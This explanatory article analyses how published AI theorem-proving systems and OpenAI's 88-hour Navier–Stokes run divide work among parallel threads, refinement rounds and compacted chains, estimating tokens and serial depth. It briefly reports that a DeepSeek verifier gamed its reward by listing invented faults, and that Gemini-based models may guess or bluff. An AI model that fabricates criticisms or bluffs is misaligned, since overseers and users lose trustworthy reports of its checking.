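The first factor on the right is the odds before reading the proof, and the second compares how likely each kind of run is to produce a proof like this one. If merged runs and single chains produce clear proofs equally often, the second factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. The argument from style therefore works only if one kind of run produces clear proofs more often than the other, and neither company has published such a comparison.

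The difference in style also has simpler possible explanations. Google gave its model a collection of high-quality solutions to learn from. Wei said that his team at OpenAI had not put as much effort into readability, although they knew how to. Brown recalled that the team had considered asking ChatGPT to rewrite the proofs more readably, and that the rewritten proofs were still correct. They chose to publish the originals for transparency. A rewrite would have changed the style completely while adding only a few thousand tokens to a run that may have contained millions.

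A short proof is no better as evidence, because the published text shows only the successful argument. The model may have spent hours on approaches that failed before writing it. If one thread wrote a 3,000-token proof from beginning to end, the run had a serial depth of at least 3,000 tokens, but that is less than half a percent of the 810,000 tokens that fit into a session at 50 tokens a second.

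The logical order of a proof can also differ from the order in which the system found its parts. Suppose a theorem follows from two independent lemmas. Two threads could prove one lemma each, and a third could combine them. A single chain could prove both lemmas in turn, or guess the theorem first and work backwards to the lemmas. All of these runs could end with the same text.

Neither Google nor OpenAI has published a log of its olympiad run that shows when each thread started and what text it received. Without one, readers can't tell whether a system joined the work of two threads. A sudden change of notation halfway through the text, or a second proof of a fact already established, might suggest that it did, but a single chain can also forget its notation or repeat itself after several hundred thousand tokens.

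## How do systems with published methods spend hours on a proof?

Unlike Google and OpenAI, several groups have described in detail how their systems work on a proof for hours. None of these systems runs one unbroken chain the whole time. Where the papers give enough detail to estimate it, a single chain lasts between a few minutes and about an hour. A program then passes proofs, criticisms or lemmas to new chains.

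### A pool of scored proofs

DeepSeek trained its open model DeepSeekMath-V2 to write and judge proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the best human scored 90.

As a generator, the model thinks, writes a proof and then grades it. As a verifier, it lists the faults in a proof and gives a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). In early training, a verifier could earn full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while listing invented faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the listed faults were real. The average quality of the criticisms then rose from 0.85 to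 0.96 in a validation test. Good criticisms matter because later threads work from them.

One attempt can use at most 128,000 tokens, or 21 minutes at 100 tokens a second. On hard problems the model often marks its own proof as invalid but has no room left to repair it. For these problems, DeepSeek uses a longer search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs in parallel and checks each one 64 times.
2. The program selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
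3. It pairs each selected proof with eight of its criticisms, preferring those that report a fault. This gives 512 pairs.
4. For each pair, a new thread writes an improved proof, which joins the pool.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 16 times, but stops as soon as a proof passes all 64 checks.

Each new thread reads one earlier proof and one criticism of it, so the search refines proofs but does not merge them. If one thread proves the first half of a theorem and another proves the second half, no later thread receives both.

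These numbers give a rough estimate of work and serial depth. Let g be the average length of an attempt, v the average length of a check, and r the number of refinement rounds. If the model checks every new proof 64 times, then

work = (64 + 512r) · (g + 64v),

depth ≤ (r + 1) · (g + v).

Shao and colleagues do not give average lengths for attempts or checks, so the table assumes 64,000 tokens for an attempt, half the limit, and 10,000 for a check. The times assume enough hardware to run all simultaneous threads at 100 tokens a second.

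| Refinement rounds | Proofs | Checks | Work (tokens) | Maximum depth (tokens) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4,096 | 45 million | 74,000 | 12 minutes |
| 1 | 576 | 36,864 | 406 million | 148,000 | 25 minutes |
| 16 | 8,256 | 528,384 | 5.8 billion | 1.26 million | 3.5 hours |

About nine tenths of the work is checking. If each check took 20,000 tokens, the full search would need 11.1 billion tokens, but its maximum depth would rise to only 1.43 million.

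A search made of fairly short attempts can therefore be deeper than a single chain of 810,000 tokens, which is what a model would generate in an olympiad session at 50 tokens a second. But the actual depth may be well below the maximum because the pool keeps old proofs. A proof from round 16 may be a revision of one from round 2, and so build on only a few earlier attempts.

### What more rounds and more samples add

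Shao and colleagues tested longer sequences of attempts on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. They ran 32 independent threads per problem. Each thread revised its previous proof until the model gave it a perfect score or the thread reached the maximum number of attempts. As they raised that maximum from one to eight, the average score of the final proofs, as graded by the model's own verifier, rose substantially. Choosing the best of the 32 proofs by the model's own grades gave a much higher score than the average thread. Adding attempts or threads also used more tokens.

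NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a small model's score on IMO-ProofBench Advanced rose from 40.7 after one round of a similar search to 53.4 after five.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger NVIDIA system that officially entered the 2026 olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff. It begins with 384 attempts, divided equally among three versions of one model. Two of the versions each check every proof eight times. If no proof passes all 16 checks, the program selects up to 16 of the best proofs and gives each to all three versions, along with up to eight criticisms. This produces 192 new attempts per round, for at most eight rounds in all.

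The team also tested the three versions separately on 30 problems worth 210 points in total, using models from other companies as graders. The scores below are for the version trained by reinforcement learning, with 128 attempts per round, and count only problems for which its checks had accepted a proof.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 47 | 82 | 109 | 137 | 137 | 151 | 151 | 152 |

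The full system, with all three versions, made most of its gain from refinement in the second round, when it rose from 91 to 160. It reached its final 167 in the third.

Adding attempts from a second version raised the score more than adding attempts from the same version. When the team doubled its first-round attempts from 128 to 256, the total score of the top-ranked proofs for all 30 problems rose only from 135 to 139. When it instead added 64 attempts from the second version, using about the same number of tokens, the total rose to 159. After eight rounds of refinement, the first version's top-ranked proofs scored 180, but that run used far more computation than the test with 256 attempts, so the two scores are not a fair comparison of how well each approach uses tokens.

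### Short lines of reasoning in long runs

The NVIDIA system found all four of its full-credit olympiad proofs within 76 minutes, three in the first round and the fourth in the second. Within 100 minutes, it had also found the proofs it would submit for the other two problems, which earned one point each. It found nothing better for those two in the rest of the 4.5-hour session.

Three of the four full solutions were therefore single attempts that started from only the problem and general instructions. Moshkov and colleagues report 2.67 billion tokens for 384 first attempts per problem in their 30-problem test. If that total covers all 30 problems, as it appears to, an attempt averaged about 232,000 tokens. The reinforcement-learning version averaged 198,000, although the longest chain in its reinforcement-learning training was 131,072 tokens. A model can thus write well beyond the length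 it trained at.

The team let the search for problem six continue after the contest. In the eighth round, after 8 hours and 25 minutes, it produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points out of 7. If every round built on the one before, the proof's serial depth was about 2 million tokens, counting 232,000 per attempt and roughly 20,000 per check. By then, the search had used 1.26 billion tokens on the problem. The extra depth may have helped, but the extra rounds also added more than a thousand new attempts.

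The stopping rule can also prolong a run. If each check independently finds a fault in a bad proof with probability p, the proof passes n checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 64 and p = 5%, it passes 3.8% of the time. But if each check wrongly faults a correct proof 2% of the time, that proof passes all 64 checks only 27% of the time.

NVIDIA's rule was similarly strict. In a test on 300 proofs, many of them difficult to judge, it accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Accepting a proof after 14 favourable checks out of 16 would have reduced wrongful rejections to 59.4% but raised wrongful acceptances to 17%. The team preferred the strict rule because a wrongful acceptance ends the search, while a wrongful rejection usually only delays it. A system may therefore keep searching for hours after a correct proof has entered its pool.

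Repeated checks do not help when they all miss the same error. In the test, one invalid proof received full marks in all 24 checks by the three versions. At the olympiad, the system's internal scores were also too high for its proofs for problems three and six.

### Extending a capped thinking budget

Outside researchers can lengthen a run by calling the same model again. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) does this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose thinking is capped at 32,768 tokens per call, or about five and a half minutes at 100 tokens a second. On IMO problems, the model almost always used the whole budget, and its solutions were mostly poor.

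Huang and Yang's program calls the model a second time to review and improve its solution, which "effectively injects another budget of reasoning tokens". Another call lists errors and gaps, and the model revises the solution in response. The program repeats these steps until the solution passes five checks or keeps showing serious faults. Huang and Yang also run the whole procedure several times independently.

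With k calls in a row, the model can think for up to 32,768 · k tokens. Matching a chain of 810,000 tokens would take 25 calls. But each new call works from a written solution and a list of faults, so an idea the model considered but left out of its solution can be lost.

The procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When each model instead chose the best of 32 separate solutions, it scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. The two methods used different amounts of computation, so the difference in results does not measure the value of sequential thinking alone.

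### Lemmas as shared memory

Systems that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, can carry results forward more reliably. Once Lean has verified a lemma, later threads can use it without rereading or trusting the reasoning behind it.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover builds its search around such lemmas. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu et al., 2025) describes three settings. In the light setting, which takes one to two hours, the system makes 8 to 16 separate attempts at a proof and refines each up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries. With this setting, it proved one 2022 IMO problem using the equivalent of 64 to 256 generated proofs, whereas single attempts without refinement needed 8,192. Each revision used Lean's feedback, so the reduction did not come from longer reasoning alone.

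The medium setting adds a second loop. When the system cannot prove a difficult lemma that the main proof depends on, it starts a separate search for a proof of that lemma, with eight attempts and up to eight refinements each. If the main proof goes through 16 refinements and waits for a lemma search each time, the longest path contains about 16 × (1 + 8) = 144 calls to the model. On PutnamBench, a set of formalised Putnam problems, the medium setting raised the number of problems solved from 201 to 331 out of 657.

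In the heavy setting, the model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, and the system tries to prove or disprove each one in the light setting. Proved conjectures go into a lemma pool, and the model uses them to propose more. After days, the pool holds several thousand facts. The system scores them, favouring lemmas that were hard to prove, and gives a few hundred of the best to the medium setting for a final attempt at the theorem.

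The first 5,000 conjectures alone can require between 320,000 and 1.28 million generated proofs. The conjectures do not depend on one another, so with enough hardware the system could work on all of them at once. A run can therefore last days without containing days of dependent reasoning. At the 2025 IMO, Seed-Prover solved problem five in the medium setting and problems three and four in the heavy setting. It also solved problem one in the heavy setting after the deadline. A separate geometry program solved problem two in two seconds.

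*Aristotle* (2025), by the Harmonic Team, describes a system that searches in smaller steps and also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. A model of more than 200 billion parameters generates a fragment of Lean code based on what remains to be proved. The fragment may finish the proof or split the task into several smaller ones. The system needs only one successful fragment to prove a task, but a fragment that splits the task succeeds only if the system can prove all the smaller tasks. The system tries the most promising fragments and then works on the hardest of the resulting tasks, so a hopeless approach tends to fail early.

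Aristotle explores many of these branches in parallel. The model thinks for a variable length of time before each fragment, but later steps don't have access to that thinking. They receive the code so far, including its comments, and the current Lean state. A deep Aristotle proof therefore comes from many separate periods of thinking, connected through the code.

An outer loop supplies the search with lemmas. The model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. If the search fails, the model revises the list of lemmas, keeping those Lean has accepted. Harmonic ran many copies of this loop in parallel, with several iterations in individual copies.

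Harmonic also retrained the model on its own search attempts while the model was still working on the problem. Earlier attempts could therefore influence later ones by changing the model, even when no text passed between them. The token count of the longest chain does not reflect this influence.

### When a system revises and when it starts again

Google's research agent Aletheia has a generator that proposes a solution, a verifier that examines it and a reviser that repairs it. If the verifier finds the solution correct, Luong and Mirrokni show, it becomes the final output. A solution with minor faults goes to the reviser, and a critical flaw sends the system back to the generator. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit.

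*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose three parts each make several calls to a Gemini model. The paper does not give the number of calls, their lengths or the limit on attempts. A published system can therefore contain parallel or sequential structure that its diagram does not show.

They separated checking from solving because the model found errors in finished solutions that it had missed while writing them. They hypothesize that a long stretch of thinking acts as misleading support for a wrong answer, and they also suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff. If the first explanation is right, a continuous chain has a disadvantage because an early mistake stays in the context with the reasoning that made it look plausible, while a fresh verifier is given only the argument.

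For the compute-scaling curves, Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think once per problem at each level of compute, without tools. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, the gains from more compute eventually levelled off. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the compute of the July 2025 version to reach the same score. They write that parallel thinking let them adjust the amount of compute. This suggests that much of the increase in compute came from additional threads, although threads may also have become longer.

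Aletheia scored 93% on the same test without tools and later 95% with a newer Gemini model. In the first run, it returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems, and those solutions earned 96% of the points available for them. On Google's PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Google could not control Aletheia's total compute precisely. Some of Aletheia's advantage over Deep Think probably comes from separate checking, but Google did not test that change alone at equal compute.

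### One agent with a working file

Several 2026 systems run a single agent for much longer. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a program from Meta that gives a model a Lean file, search tools and immediate error messages. The model edits the file until it submits a proof or reaches a fixed number of turns. If the proof fails, another model call summarizes the transcript as proved results, lessons from failures and useful lemma names. The model then continues from this summary and the current file until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit.

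This is a compacted chain with an external memory, because the file keeps exact code that the summary might omit. h1's successful attempts used up to 1,123 compactions and ran for up to 95 hours. These were single attempts without parallel copies, but their longest unbroken contexts were far shorter than the whole run.

The team varied the number of turns between compactions. On 100 Putnam problems, h1 with Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when it compacted every turn, 72 when every ten turns and 60 when every 200. An intermediate interval therefore worked best, and the pattern was similar on a set of PhD-level algebra problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

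They also compared longer attempts with repeated ones on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Matching or exceeding that rate with three attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. The result favours longer attempts at moderate cost, but those attempts contained many compactions, so they do not test an unbroken chain.

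ByteDance made a similar change to its system. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the model submits one lemma at a time, stores it once Lean accepts it and can summarise its work when its interaction budget runs out. The program in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) divides work into sessions for solving, reviewing, maintaining a wiki and verifying. It proved 251 of 304 problems on a Lean test, compared with 112 in the official GPT-5.6 result.

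Natural-language systems need a different kind of memory because Lean cannot certify their intermediate claims. The agent in *RMA* (2026) stores proofs, unresolved issues and earlier attempts, then selects a limited amount of this material for each task. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes another system, Danus, in which parallel workers share a graph of facts that a separate language model has reviewed, so a false lemma that passes review can mislead every worker that uses it.

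### The procedures compared

"Longest chain" in the table means the longest single stretch of reasoning before a restart or compaction. The NVIDIA length is the estimated average given above, because the maximum is not public.

| System | Threads | Longest chain | Rounds | What the next thread receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2, from Shao and colleagues | 64, then 512 per round | 128,000 tokens | Up to 16 refinements | One proof and one criticism |
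| NVIDIA's system, from Moshkov and colleagues | 384, then 192 per round | About 232,000 tokens on average | Up to 8, including the first | One proof and up to eight criticisms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro pipeline, from Huang and Yang | One per run, with independent reruns | 32,768 thinking tokens | Until acceptance or rejection | A solution and a list of faults |
| Seed-Prover, heavy setting, from Chen, Gu and colleagues | 8–16 for each of about 5,000 conjectures | Unpublished | 8–16 refinements per conjecture, then the medium setting | Proved lemmas, Lean messages and summaries |
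| Aristotle, from *Aristotle* | Many, number unpublished | Unpublished | Several, number unpublished | Lean code, comments and proved lemmas; retraining also changes the model |
| Aletheia, from Feng and colleagues | Unpublished | Unpublished | Up to a preset, unpublished limit | For revision, a candidate solution and the verifier's findings |
| h1, from Moalla and colleagues | One | One block of turns; token length unpublished | Up to 1,123 compactions in a successful attempt | A summary and the current Lean file |

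### How far these systems can stand in for undisclosed ones

The published systems show that a gold-medal result does not require one chain lasting several hours. Like Google and OpenAI, DeepSeek and NVIDIA reached that level with natural-language proofs and no proof checker. Their methods are also consistent with what Google and OpenAI have disclosed, which is that both used parallel threads and that Google's system combined or revised ideas.

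Outside researchers can usually only make more calls to an existing model. Huang and Yang needed several calls because Gemini's thinking budget was limited to 32,768 tokens. A laboratory can raise such a limit or train a model to use more of its context. DeepSeek and NVIDIA could train their own models and still used many separate attempts, so their choices are better evidence than Huang and Yang's. Even so, OpenAI's experimental model may have been able to work productively in one chain for much longer.

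A stronger model may also need a less elaborate procedure. Moalla and colleagues found that h1's simple loop often matched specialised systems at similar cost, and that a newer model in the same loop could close a remaining gap. A complicated procedure built around a weaker model is therefore poor evidence that a leading laboratory used the same procedure.

Lean-based systems are weaker proxies for the 2025 runs by Google and OpenAI. Seed-Prover can collect thousands of lemmas because Lean checks them reliably and with little compute. A natural-language system with a similar pool would have to use far more compute on checking or risk building on false results.

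The comparison is also not a reliable way to infer details that a company has left out. Shao and colleagues cite Google's 2025 result to show that language models can verify complex proofs. Their own system supports that claim, but it isn't evidence that Deep Think chose its final proofs through repeated checks like DeepSeek's.

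## How was the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run organised?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in finite time.

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit, about 88 hours after the first agents started work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives approximate numbers of agents, messages and tokens. The company has published none of these figures for its 2025 olympiad run. The agents worked in groups and exchanged messages within them. At least twice, OpenAI's staff put results from one part of the effort into the prompts for another.

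### Groups with different instructions

The effort began on Tuesday, 1 September, after OpenAI's staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They tried a new model, still in training, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and solving any of them settles it. Versions A and B require a proof that flows stay smooth, while C and D require an example of a breakdown. OpenAI suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Some of the variety therefore came from the prompts, unlike in ordinary parallel sampling. A group given C and D would keep looking for a breakdown even if most agents would otherwise have tried to prove smoothness.

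OpenAI writes that "after some time" its staff used Codex, its coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group. They then gave the groups follow-up prompts that drew on these intermediate results, which in effect merged the groups' work. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. OpenAI does not say how many groups there were, how long the new prompts were, or whether Codex consolidated the insights once or repeatedly.

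OpenAI also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run, much as Harmonic had retrained Aristotle, so some of the later progress may have come from a better model rather than from merging. OpenAI has not said whether the further training used anything from the Navier–Stokes effort. The new version could read an agent's earlier text but had to process it again, because it could not use the keys and values stored by the previous version.

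The agents reached their proof on Saturday, 5 September. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it, bringing the total to about 105 hours.

### The Euler result as a seed

OpenAI had also given the system some problems it considered easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. The question was again whether a smooth flow can break down, this time with no outside force acting on it. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and found a smooth flow that breaks down.

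In OpenAI's account, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that solved Navier–Stokes, and about 100 in the Euler group. Reports of the run can give the impression that the larger group worked throughout. For example, *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes about 10,000 agents searching for some 88 hours.

After seeing the Euler proof, OpenAI's staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the remaining problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result into those agents' prompts. If the Euler group took 50 of the 88 hours, agents given its result had at most 38 hours to use it, though the groups already working on Navier–Stokes had spent longer on the problem.

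The two published proofs give some idea of what the seed could have contributed. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, OpenAI's 56-page paper, starts from a smooth flow and adds a small, localised oscillation. Shear in the flow, where neighbouring layers move at different speeds, amplifies this oscillation until it creates a stronger shear. The resulting flow then amplifies a still smaller oscillation, and the process repeats endlessly.

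*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* also uses localised oscillations that grow by drawing energy from shear, but for a different purpose. Here the breakdown comes from a shrinking vortex, which on its own would need an outside force that becomes infinite, and that would defeat the point of the example. The oscillations carry momentum through the fluid, which cancels the infinite part of the force.

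The Euler proof may therefore have supplied a useful technique, but not the whole mechanism. The agents could read the literature and might have found the technique there instead, since both papers build on the same earlier work about waves in a moving fluid. OpenAI reports no comparison with a group that lacked the Euler result. OpenAI also moved agents to Navier–Stokes because of that result, which could have helped even if they didn't use the Euler proof.

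### What people decided

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, by the technology firm noze, lists the main human decisions. People chose which version of the problem each group received, added the easier problems, moved agents after the Euler result, arranged for insights to pass between groups, and had the proof formalised. noze concludes that none of these was a capability of the model. That is too strong for the passing of insights, because Codex consolidated them, although people decided to use it.

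These decisions barely affect the token counts. A person who reads a result and changes a prompt may add only a few hundred words, but the change can redirect thousands of agents. It also connects the two pieces of work, since what the agents write next depends on the result the person read. Without seeing the prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much mathematical guidance the prompts contained beyond the agents' own findings.

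The choice of problem is also part of a dispute over credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned of from his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says that it did not access their user data, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

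### What the token counts imply

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes. The table is based on the assumptions that the 10,000 agents in the successful group produced all of this output and that each chain grows by 100 tokens a second. The first assumption overstates the group's output, because other groups also worked on the problem. OpenAI has not published the model's speed.

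| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per agent | 130 billion / 10,000 | 13 million |
| Messages per agent | 2.7 million / 10,000 | 270 |
| Tokens written per message sent | 130 billion / 2.7 million | about 48,000 |
| Longest possible chain in 88 hours | 88 × 3,600 × 100 | 31.7 million tokens |
| That chain's share of all tokens | 31.7 million / 130 billion | 0.024% |
| Average number of chains running at once | 130 billion / 31.7 million | about 4,100 |

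At any reasonable writing speed, the run must have used a very large number of parallel chains. Even at 1,000 tokens a second, a single chain writing for all 88 hours would have produced only 0.24% of the 130 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, an average of 4,100 chains would have had to write at once throughout the run. If the agents wrote all the tokens in the last 38 hours, that number rises to about 9,500. This is close to the reported 10,000, but the match may be a coincidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the agents wrote before the Euler result or how long they spent running code.

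An average of 13 million tokens per agent is too much for one unbroken chain in any context window that OpenAI has published. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1.05 million tokens, so an agent's output alone would fill it more than 12 times. The figure of 10,000 is for agents working at the same time, so some may have stopped and been replaced, in which case a typical agent wrote less. Either way, the run must have relied on compaction, restarts or fresh agents, unless the internal model's window was more than ten times as large as Astra's.

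The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, which takes eight minutes at 100 tokens a second. A few coordinating agents may have sent most of the messages while others worked alone for hours, so this average does not measure the length of a typical stretch of reasoning. Across all the problems, the system sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens. Excluding Navier–Stokes, it wrote about 77,000 tokens per message. The Navier–Stokes agents therefore sent more messages per token, perhaps because larger groups need more coordination.

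No agent could have fit all 2.7 million messages in its context window. At only 100 tokens each, they would total 270 million tokens, enough to fill Astra's context window 257 times. Each agent must have worked from a small selection of messages or from summaries, so most agents could have missed a useful lemma.

### How long the decisive path was

Serial depth is much harder to estimate than total work. At 100 tokens a second, it could have been at most 31.7 million tokens, with 18 million in the 50 hours before the Euler result and 13.7 million in the 38 hours after it. The chain of dependent work could pass between agents, because a message makes the recipient's later work depend on the sender's. But to reach the maximum, some agent would have had to be writing at every moment, and each part of the chain would have had to build on the previous one.

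The path may also have been far shorter. Suppose the essential reasoning took 100,000 tokens each for the Euler proof, the insights that Codex consolidated and the final proof. The depth would then be about 300,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the maximum. All the other tokens could have come from failed approaches, repeated discoveries and checks. OpenAI's published figures fit both cases.

The final proof runs to 165 pages, and its parts depend closely on one another. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the core of the vortex has a radius proportional to τ^(1/2) and a height proportional to τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Its speed is proportional to τ^(−1/2 − h), which grows without limit as τ approaches zero. Energy depends on the square of the speed times the volume:

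energy ∝ τ^(−1 − 2h) · τ^(3/2 − h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

The exponent on the right is positive, so the energy of the core shrinks to zero even as its speed becomes infinite. The shape of the vortex must also leave a force that the oscillations can cancel, so the shape and the directions of the oscillations are chosen together. Further corrections then remove the remaining errors.

Leiphone argues that such a problem suits many agents better than a single thread. A vortex may break down as intended but leave a force that no combination of oscillations can cancel. Fixing this problem may spoil the vortex's connection to the surrounding flow, and an approach can look sound for dozens of steps before it fails. Because the agents keep many candidate designs under consideration, they can learn from each failure.

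This is an inference from the finished proof, and OpenAI has not disclosed it. The same features are also a reason to want longer chains. To find out whether a change to the vortex works, an agent has to follow its consequences through all the later steps. More agents can test more designs at once, but they can't test any one design faster unless they can divide its steps among them.

The length of a mathematical construction does not indicate how the run was organised either. The Euler proof repeats its amplification step infinitely often, but the agents needed only one general argument that the step can always be repeated.

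### Would fewer agents have been enough?

Suppose, for simplicity, that each agent has an independent chance p of finding the proof. With N agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of success, a team of 10,000 succeeds 63% of the time and a team of 100 only 1% of the time. If each agent's chance is one in 100, about 460 agents are enough for a 99% chance, and the other 9,540 add almost nothing. One success by 10,000 agents is unsurprising in either case. The real agents shared results, so their chances were not independent, but a single successful run still does not show how many agents it needed.

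The Euler result is some evidence that far fewer agents can solve a major problem. At 100 tokens a second, with one chain per agent, 100 agents could have generated at most 1.8 billion tokens in 50 hours, less than 2% of the Navier–Stokes total. But the Euler problem may have been easier, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported results from single agents on other problems, so the number of agents needed probably varies a lot from problem to problem.

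Willison (2026) estimates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same rate, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios. A run of 100 agents writing without pause for 88 hours would cost about $158,000. OpenAI could afford to repeat the search several times at that size, starting from the same Euler result and consolidated prompts, but it would have to use a model that had not trained on the published proof and keep the proof out of the agents' copy of the internet.

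## Does a single agent with a single prompt mean a single chain?

On 6 October 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says "most" rather than "almost all".

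"One agent, one prompt" describes how people used the system. A single agent may still compact its chain, start again or open several threads, so these results may not be hundreds of examples of one long chain.

### What the description rules out

Unlike the Navier–Stokes run, a run with one agent and one prompt has no group of agents exchanging messages and no follow-up prompt in which someone at OpenAI supplies a result from elsewhere.

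The amount of computation also rules out a very large team. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the average result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If 10,000 agents shared even 20 million tokens equally, each would have 2,000, about enough for a page or two of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote 6,500 times as much.

But a smaller parallel search would fit. A hundred threads could generate 200,000 tokens each, close to the average length of a first attempt in NVIDIA's olympiad system.

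In systems from other companies, the number of agents is a poor guide to whether a run is a single continuous chain. Meta's h1 is one agent without parallel copies, yet one of its successful attempts contained 1,123 compactions. Google's Deep Think takes one prompt and returns one answer, but runs several threads in between. OpenAI also routinely uses compaction with its own models. It found that GPT-5.6 did better on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with two settings that preserved its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction.

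"A single prompt" can also describe a result from a prompt that was run many times. Suppose one run on a problem succeeds 5% of the time. If a laboratory sends the same prompt 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The successful run would still be one agent answering one prompt, but the other 19 runs would be parallel sampling. A program around the model can also send it further messages, such as a request to check the proof, even if a person wrote only one prompt.

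### What three hours of Pro thinking measures

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the "equivalent compute of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". This is an amount of computation, so it doesn't show how long the work took.

Pro is a ChatGPT mode that uses extra computation on hard questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* groups GPT-5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy as "compute-intensive" settings. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 Pro in August 2025, it said the mode used parallel test-time compute. Later versions may work differently, but if Pro still runs several threads, an hour of Pro thinking contains several thread-hours of computation.

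The number of tokens that three hours of Pro thinking would buy can be written as

n = k · s · t · (c₁ / c₂),

where k is the number of threads that Pro runs at once, s is the speed of each thread, and t is 10,800 seconds. The last factor compares c₁, the computation per token in Pro's model, with c₂, the computation per token in the internal model. With one thread, 100 tokens a second and equal costs, n is 1.08 million. If Pro runs eight threads and the internal model needs twice as much computation per token, n is 4.3 million. At equal costs, the estimate by Leech and colleagues would correspond to a Pro mode with anywhere from one to 18 threads.

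An agent could spend that budget in many ways. The table assumes 10 million tokens, in the middle of the estimated range, and 100 tokens a second per thread. It leaves out the short summaries.

| What the agent might have done | Longest unbroken stretch (tokens) | Serial depth (tokens) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken chain | 10 million | 10 million | 28 hours |
| One chain, compacted after every 200,000 tokens | 200,000 | 10 million, through summaries | 28 hours |
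| Ten separate threads | 1 million | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
| Ten threads, merged after every 200,000 tokens | 200,000 | 1 million, through summaries | 2.8 hours |
| 50 restarts from nothing, one after another | 200,000 | 200,000 | 28 hours |

The chain in the first row would need a context window nearly ten times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, so an unbroken chain is unlikely at this budget. At the low end of the estimate, a chain of a million tokens would just fit into Astra's window, and the agent could have written it without compaction. The answer therefore depends on where the true token count falls within the estimate.

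The compute figure sets an upper limit on average serial depth, because a run cannot have more dependent tokens than total tokens. If the estimate is right, the average was at most 20 million tokens. A single run could have been much longer than the average. For example, if 371 results took two hours of Pro thinking each and one took 374 hours, the average would still be three hours.

### Results outside the standard procedure

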